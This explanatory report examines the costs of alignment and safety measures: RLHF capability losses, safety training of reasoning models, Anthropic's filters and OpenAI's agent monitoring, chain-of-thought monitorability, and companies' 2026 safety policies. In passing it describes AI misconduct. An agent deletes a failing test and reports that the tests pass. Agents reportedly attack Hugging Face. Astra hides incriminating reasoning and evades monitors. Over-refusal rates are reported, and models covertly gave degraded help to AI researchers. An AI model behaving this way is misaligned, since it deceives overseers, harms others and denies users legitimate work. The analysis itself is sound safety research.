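Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who built InstructGPT, reported an early measurement of how alignment training affects a model's abilities in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on people's demonstrations and then on predictions of which answers people would prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows scores on four standard tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

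| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading that needs counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translating French into English (WMT 2015) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF alone cut the model's translation score by a third and its SQuADv2 score by a quarter. The team then mixed in the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on, so that each update also trained the model to predict ordinary writing. This recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. It worked less well when the prompts had no worked examples, where RLHF alone cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1 and adding the text raised it only to 15.2.

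The team also tried a simpler repair on a model with 1.3 billion parameters by increasing the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. Even a penalty 100 times the normal size didn't fully restore the lost scores, and it reduced the reward the model earned. Preserving old skills seems to require continued training on the original training data.

Mixing in pretraining text doubled the RLHF training time. Even so, training the final model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations per second for a day.) Leike's estimate of 5–20% was higher because it also covered people's time and software.

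More alignment training can further reduce a model's abilities. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of RLHF for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

InstructGPT also improved in some respects. On a test of common misconceptions, its answers were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was therefore better at summarizing, though slightly worse at some translation tasks.

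*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF similarly made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines a model's parameters from before and after alignment, but a slight loss remained.

### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

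Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that the alignment tax depends on a model's size. They tried to align models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with a prompt alone. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant.

The prompt made small models much worse at programming, perhaps by confusing them, while the largest models did about as well as without it or slightly better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by roughly the same amount at every model size. A model also has to process the prompt each time it answers, which Askell and colleagues avoided by training the model to behave as if it had been given the prompt.

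Four months later, the company tested RLHF in the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models' average accuracy on seven tests before and after RLHF training to help users and refuse harmful requests. Small models scored much lower after RLHF, which the paper described as "severe" alignment taxes. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when prompts had no worked examples and about the same when they did. The exception was TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, on which these larger models did worse. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already received extra training on code.

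The choice of tests may partly explain why OpenAI's model lost ability when Anthropic's smaller ones did not. OpenAI's largest losses were in translation and reading comprehension, which Anthropic's average left out, and most of Anthropic's seven tests were multiple-choice. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, InstructGPT lost three points when trained without the pretraining text and gained three when trained with it. Whether alignment training appears to reduce a model's abilities therefore depends on both the tests and the training method.

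Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who study only small models could reach the wrong conclusions about large ones. Here, such researchers would overestimate the alignment tax. If the loss disappears as models grow, alignment becomes more competitive for the systems that matter most. But this pattern comes from one family of models, trained in one way, and the next big change in training brought large losses back.

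### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the effects of safety training after this reasoning training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from the ordinary model Qwen-32B-instruct, for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples. In one set of examples, DirectRefusal, each harmful question came with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the answer followed a long chain of thought.

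The harmful score in the table is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, GPQA contains doctoral-level science questions, and MATH500 contains difficult mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
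| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at all three tests than it had been before reasoning training. Its developers would have done better to sell that earlier model, unless they wanted the lowest possible harmful score. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

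This training took about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain, on eight GPUs. Both methods therefore do very well on training competitiveness, but DirectRefusal does very badly on performance competitiveness. Nearly all of the alignment tax comes from lost performance rather than computing costs.

Huang and colleagues found similar losses in two other reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, a DeepSeek model and LIMO. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point, but the model's harmful score fell only from 50.7 to 42.1. It lowered LIMO's GPQA score by eight points, and LIMO's harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5.

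The researchers concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. They acknowledged that their procedure simplified what developers do. A developer can also combine the two kinds of training, use many more examples, or reward the model for both safety and correct reasoning. Later experiments have tested some of these alternatives.

### Attempts to remove the loss

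Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little harm to the DeepSeek model's abilities because a related model had written SafeChain's examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a technique in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before safety training, they had a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the examples in its own words. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original.

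Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests. The table shows the results after safety training.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
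| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal, 58% of the loss from R1-ACT and 20% of the loss from STAR-1, with little effect on safety. But the rewritten versions still lowered scores by 9 to 16 points, or 16–27% of the original score. That is more than the 10% that Leike thought might already be prohibitive in a competitive market.

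Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, describe a technique that they say effectively eliminates the tax. They train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. Each step of training calculates a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the parameters, for each of the two aims. If the two directions conflict, the technique removes the part of the safety gradient that would harm reasoning. With *g*ₛ as the safety gradient and *g*ᵣ as the reasoning gradient, the corrected safety gradient is

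*g*ₛ − min(0, *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ) *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|².

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a reasoning gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−3, 4). The safety gradient would move the first parameter the wrong way for reasoning. The correction changes the safety gradient to (0, 4), which still improves safety but leaves the first parameter unchanged. If the two gradients don't conflict, the correction does nothing.

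Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss is limited by a sum of terms that shrink with the square of the step size. This guarantee covers only the reasoning measured by the training problems, and the limit can be loose if the steps are large.

In their experiments, the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose by 1.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 in one with 7 billion and rose by 0.5 in one with 14 billion. The three models' average safety scores rose from 31 to 83, from 44 to 93 and from 66 to 94, respectively. They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

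These results are impressive on average, but they include some losses. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on a programming benchmark fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Gradient correction also seems to explain only part of the success. Without the correction, the same model lost another 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them before alignment and 22.3% afterwards, even though the team had trained it on harmless questions to prevent this. When trained without those questions, it refused 47.7%. Refusing reasonable requests also reduces what customers can do with the model, so the claim that the tax is gone is true only of the reasoning tests.

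### Changing what a model learns or how it earns rewards

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A user may be able to train such a model to stop refusing, but teaching it the missing knowledge should be harder.

Earlier evidence suggests that making models less harmful modestly reduces their abilities. Ouyang and colleagues report that when Ngo and colleagues removed training documents likely to lead to certain harmful phrases, the resulting models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. Ouyang and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that attempts to reduce toxic writing could make models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because such text was correlated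 with toxic writing in the data.

Filtering training data probably makes a model much less useful for some customers than for others. Suppose a filter removes one document in a thousand, including half of everything written about viruses. Most chatbot users wouldn't notice, but a vaccine company would. Mistakes in filtering can also take much longer to fix than mistakes in fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues could have repeated their safety training in ten minutes, whereas a developer who discovers a mistake in a filter may have to train the whole model again.

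A different technique, *MONA* (2025), limits how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, even much later. This teaches useful planning, but it can also teach a model to cheat in several steps. For example, if a model writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes, it may learn to write easy tests.

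Under MONA, each action earns credit only for its own immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later steps. In the example, writing easy tests earns no credit when the program later passes them, and an overseer who notices that the tests are easy gives them a low score. The model may still find ways to fool the overseer in a single step, but the researchers consider that problem easier to solve.

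The alignment tax of MONA should depend on how well the overseer can judge plans. If the overseer can tell which first steps are promising, the model can learn nearly everything it would have learned from long-term rewards. The model probably won't learn plans that trial and error would have discovered but the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano's particle accelerator example has the same difficulty. The tax may therefore be small for ordinary office work, where people recognise good plans, and large for research, where the most valuable plans may look strange.

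OpenAI has also experimented with models that are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained so that most of their parameters are zero. The researchers looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a given task. On simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text comparably well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact made the model much worse at the task.

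*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining parameters one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Inspecting a model could help developers notice that it has learned the wrong goal, though inspection alone doesn't align it.

Comparing sparse and ordinary models that predict text comparably well leaves out the tax, because sparse models are far less efficient. A developer who spends the same amount on an ordinary model gets a much more capable one, so customers would have little reason to buy the sparse one. However, the OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with an existing ordinary model, using simple conversions between the two so that parts of one can stand in for parts of the other. If this works at scale, a company could sell the ordinary model and study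 the sparse one. The tax would then be mostly a development cost, without a large loss of performance.

### Which techniques cost little

The experiments suggest the following rough classification.

| Effect on ability | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Gain | RLHF in Anthropic's larger models, on tests without worked examples |
| Small loss or none | A prompt in large models; RLHF mixed with pretraining text, on most tests; SAVeR², apart from its refusals |
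| Large loss | A prompt or RLHF in small models; training reasoning models on refusals written elsewhere; weight-sparse models |

*MONA* and *Deep Ignorance* aren't in the table because the alignment tax in *MONA* depends so much on the overseer, and the tax in *Deep Ignorance* depends so much on the knowledge a customer needs.

Several of the techniques that reduced abilities least kept part of the training close to what the model already did. InstructGPT's developers kept training it on ordinary text, and Sun and colleagues kept training their models on reasoning problems. Xie and colleagues reduced the loss of ability by making the new material resemble what the model already wrote. The large losses came from short, narrow training on unfamiliar text. This suggests that much of the measured loss comes from how developers carry out alignment training rather than from making a model refuse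 harmful requests.

The same technique can also impose very different taxes on different models. Xie and colleagues found that training on the original STAR-1 examples lowered the MATH500 score of s1.1-7B from 81.4 to 54.3. Sun and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size only from 92.8 to 90.4. The teams may have used different training settings, so the difference between the models may not fully explain the gap. Either way, we can't infer the tax on one company's model from an experiment on another's.

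### How far the measurements reach

Small tests make small differences hard to interpret. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, which is all that Sun and colleagues' smallest model gained. The fall from 12 correct answers to 4 after DirectRefusal is much harder to attribute to chance. These tests also consist only of short tasks. A model that loses one point on mathematics problems might lose much more on a job that requires hundreds of correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 99.9% finishes a 100-step job about 90% of the time, but at 99% it finishes only about 37% of the time.

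A comparison with the unaligned baseline also doesn't show how a model would do against its rivals. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, before any safety training, while the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4. Even if safety training hadn't lowered its score, s1.1-7B would have been far behind on that test. Ouyang and colleagues did include something like rivals, which they made by training GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks. People compared each model's answers with those of the same reference model, and preferred InstructGPT's 73% of the time and the two alternatives' 27% and 30% of the time.

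The most serious limit of these experiments is that their results may not hold for more capable models. The safety scores in the recent experiments mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids harmful content, not whether it is hiding goals of its own. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and they suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, safety training may take little training because the model has already learned what people consider harmful. Developers can't rely on such knowledge when aligning a model on work that people can't judge.

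Improving a model's abilities may also undo its alignment. The model in Huang and colleagues' experiment gave harmful answers to 17% of the harmful questions before its reasoning training and to 60% afterwards. The developers of such a model have to align it again, this time with a much larger loss of ability. If today's techniques eventually stop working, as *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* predicts, a technique can be competitive on every benchmark and still leave developers without an aligned system to sell.

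## The running cost of safeguards on deployed models

Safeguards that check a deployed model's answers add to its running cost, and the added cost grows with the number of customers. Many of these safeguards aren't strictly alignment techniques. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas, for example, doesn't change what the chatbot is trying to do. But the filter still uses compute or blocks some useful answers, and a rival can gain by skipping it, so the argument about competition applies to filters too.

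Nearly all the published figures come from the companies that sell the models. These companies choose which conversations to sample and which results to release. Outsiders can count the refusals they run into, but they can't measure how much compute a company uses for safety.

### How filters became cheaper

In February 2025, Anthropic announced filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters are AI models that read the requests and the answers. Anthropic wrote rules about what Claude may help with, generated example conversations from them, and trained the filters on the examples.

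Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the first prototype of its filters refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra compute. The full paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an improved version added 23.7% to inference compute. Part of the reduction in compute came from building the filters out of a smaller Claude model. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the improved filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

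*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor and compares four designs. The table sets the compute cost of the first-generation filters at 100.

| Design | Compute cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and the answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter for everything, a strong one for whatever it flags | 27.8 | 0.036% |
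| A probe for everything, a probe and a strong filter for whatever it flags | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of an exchange together made the filter more accurate, but it used 50% more compute than the first generation. The team then put a screening filter that needs less compute in front of it. The screening filter can raise many false alarms without annoying customers, because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. Finally, the team replaced the screening filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model has already produced while writing its answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that getting this information takes almost no extra compute.

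If the first generation added 23.7% to inference compute, the last design should add 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The saving depends on the probe flagging few exchanges. If it flagged 5% of them, running the 150-unit filter on those would use 7.5 units of compute, more than twice the total in the table. So either the probe flags fewer than that or the second stage also ended up needing less compute.

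The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from those 19 conversations. When the team rebuilt the first-generation filters and ran them on real traffic, the refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The last step, from the third design to the fourth, raised refusals a little but cut compute eightfold.

These filters are a good test of the claim that an uncompetitive technique isn't worth developing. Applied strictly, that claim would have ruled out the prototype. But within about a year of the announcement, its successor added roughly 1% to running costs, and the team found some of the savings only by working on a filter that was too expensive. For example, the team put a cheaper filter in front of the joint filter because the joint filter was expensive to run. The result fits the weaker claim that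 competitiveness should guide research.

Still, we can't infer from one success how often costly techniques become cheap. Anthropic already considered the improved version of 2025 affordable enough to be practical. Developers can also describe a weapons request in advance and generate thousands of examples of it, which they can't easily do for an AI system with hidden goals. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, found that Google DeepMind had arrived at much the same design for requests about cyberattacks. The savings therefore don't seem to depend on anything peculiar to Claude. But the review also observed that both companies' filters address misuse by people, not misaligned models.

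### Harmless requests that get a worse answer

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 is refused on average. The rate could be much higher for a virologist, whose requests may nearly all look suspicious.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology requests. The system sends blocked requests to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing earlier spared all customers that delay but gave some of them worse performance.

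People asking about biology lost most, including patients trying to understand their test results and doctors with clinical questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Better filters won't remove this part of the loss, because Anthropic blocks such requests on purpose. It has proposed checking who these users are and then giving them more permissive safeguards.

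*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the independent testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5, the model fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another independent tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

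The two ways of scoring can give very different taxes. Suppose the stronger model solves 70% of tasks and the weaker one 60%, and a filter flags 8% of tasks, which are no harder than the rest. If flagged tasks fall back to the weaker model, the average score drops by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points. If the system refuses them, it drops by 0.08 × 70 = 5.6 points. Fallback removes most of the average loss, but a biologist whose requests all go to the weaker model still loses the full 10 points.

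Programmers faced a similar loss. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's filters fired on 42% of the tasks in a coding benchmark with Fable 5 but only 5% with Opus 5. The filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never fired on that benchmark. A customer choosing between the two companies would notice the difference, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI's filters were more precise or let more through.

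The loss can also grow as models improve. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept a wider safety margin around cybersecurity because the new model was better at it. The filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to be triggered than Opus 5's. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity in each session. Engineers were making the filters more precise, but each more dangerous model gave them a reason to block more. Whether safeguards meet Leike's condition that the alignment tax must not keep rising from one generation to the next depends on whether precision improves fast enough to offset the extra blocking.

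Customers can notice a fallback only if the company tells them. Fable 5 originally gave less effective help to people doing certain work on advanced language models, without disclosing this. After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Hidden limits like this make the tax hard to measure from outside the company, because a bad answer could equally be the best the model can do.

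OpenAI publishes less about who bears the loss. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but gives no refusal rates. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. This confines the extra refusals to a smaller group, but users flagged by mistake have more of their harmless requests refused.

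### Watching what AI agents do

Filters for weapons requests mainly guard against misuse by people. Companies also monitor their AI agents, which can run programs and use other tools, in case the agents themselves do something harmful, and this monitoring is more expensive than the filters.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers, with large differences between kinds of work.

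This design also begins with a cheap check of everything, but it costs about twenty times as much as Anthropic's filters. OpenAI hasn't broken the figure down. One plausible reason for the higher cost is that an investigator has to follow an agent through hours of work, while a weapons filter checks a conversation for known topics.

OpenAI's total overhead depends on how much of its inference compute it monitors. If it monitored 30%, a 20% overhead on that part would add 6% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose this share. In August, a spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it. In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost", and the August statement doesn't settle who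 pays for this added monitoring. By November, monitoring covered most uses of OpenAI's frontier models, inside and outside the company, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### The price of readable reasoning

Monitors work much better when they can read a model's chain of thought. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might delete a test that the program keeps failing, then report only that all the tests pass. Its plan to delete the test may still appear in its chain of thought.

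OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The researchers built 13 evaluations, some of which changed something about a task and checked whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. There were exceptions, and monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

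A chain of thought is informative partly because developers usually reward the model only for its final answer. Training then favours whatever written steps lead to good answers, including steps that would look bad to a reader. If developers also rewarded reasoning that looks good, the model could learn to leave out a plan to delete a test and still delete it.

A model's reasoning can also become harder to monitor when no one grades its content. Every token costs money, so developers have a commercial reason to reward short chains of thought, which give a monitor less to read. A model may also get higher rewards by avoiding lines of reasoning that tend to end in bad answers. Larger models do more computation for each token, so more of their work can happen without appearing in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses an extreme case in which a model reasons in long lists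 of numbers and writes no words until it answers. Overseers would then have little to read even if training put no pressure on the reasoning.

The OpenAI researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of a hundred, and compared them at equal levels of ability. They found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly. The smaller model did about as well and was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

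OpenAI's summary gives no compute figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. The large model uses 4 units of compute per token and the small one uses 1. A monitor uses 0.1 units to read each token.

| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Compute for writing | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Compute for monitoring | 100 | 600 |
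| Total | 4,100 | 6,600 |

Switching to the small model raises the compute for writing by 50%. Including the monitor, which must read six times as much, the increase is 61%. Even if the small model writes twice as fast, its customers wait three times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, though it acknowledged that some companies would care about it.

The developer could instead limit the small model to the 4,000 units that the large one uses. The small model would then write only 4,000 tokens and do slightly worse on the tasks. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for this small loss of ability. A developer can also reduce the average tax by using the small model only where the danger is greatest. If that were a tenth of its work, such as agents with access to sensitive systems, and all tasks cost the same, the average tax would be about 6%.

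This option probably isn't available for the hardest tasks. The small model can catch up by writing more when the large model would otherwise have run at low effort, but it may not match the large model's best work at any length. The evidence for the tax is also thin. OpenAI trained each model only once, one of them didn't fit the trend, and the tests of ability covered only mathematics, science and programming.

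Follow-up questions may add less overhead. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it questions such as whether it had done anything sketchy, and let the monitor read the new chain of thought. This improved monitoring, particularly when the original reasoning was short. A developer can limit such questions to cases where something looks wrong. If it questions 5% of answers, and each question uses half as much compute as the original answer, the overhead is 2.5%. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

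### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

In that December 2025 evaluation, OpenAI suggested that developers might eventually have to accept the monitorability tax to deploy more capable models safely. It also found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. In a later OpenAI test, reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored.

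This changed with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes escape the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to. The model's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability "has no good substitute now", according to the newsletter Transformer.

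OpenAI stressed that this evidence came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that its reasoning revealed less. The second explanation is less likely because OpenAI's monitors also read actions, but the flag count alone can't rule it out.

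Competition may be making this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that passes text through the same parts of the network several times before writing the next token, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the chain of thought. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about rivals who might copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. His concern closely resembles Christiano's argument. A company that refuses a more efficient design to keep its models readable bears the whole disadvantage, because its rivals can still use that design.

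By November, OpenAI's researchers expected the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. The researchers called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra model was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

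One precaution, keeping automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training, uses no inference compute. But a grader that could read the reasoning would sometimes notice that a model had cheated to reach a correct answer, and could withhold the reward. It is unclear how much developers lose by giving this up. They can also expose the chain of thought to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's disclosure that this had happened in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI found no sign that it had damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

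If a model's reasoning becomes less readable and omits more of what matters, monitoring it with the same 20% compute overhead will detect less misbehaviour. The company can then rely more on monitoring the model's actions, which worked much less well in OpenAI's evaluations, or accept the monitorability tax on top of the monitoring overhead.

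## What AI companies did when safety cost them time or sales

Filters and monitoring add a little to the cost of every answer. When a company delays a model, it loses months or sales all at once, while its rivals may carry on. The large AI companies say how they would handle this in their frontier safety policies, which are published rules on the safeguards they need before training or releasing more dangerous models. In 2026 several of them also had to handle it in practice.

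### Policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, made no exception for a close race with competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

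Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Christiano used similar reasoning, but to argue for more competitive alignment techniques.

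The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap between the two widens as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, using safeguards it already has and can afford, including filters that now add only about 1% to running costs. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection against attackers backed by the most powerful states, but says it can't guarantee safety at that level on its own.

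An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. In this list, a "highly capable" model is mainly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
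| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The list has no promise to delay when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is the situation that the argument for competitive techniques is about. Even the first promise can lapse before a technique is finished. A company that is four months ahead could begin a delay for a technique that takes six months, find after three months that its lead is no longer significant, and go ahead with the technique half finished.

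Anthropic had a second reason for the change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had given up several earlier promises, including one to hold back when going ahead was dangerous. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related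 to competitors.

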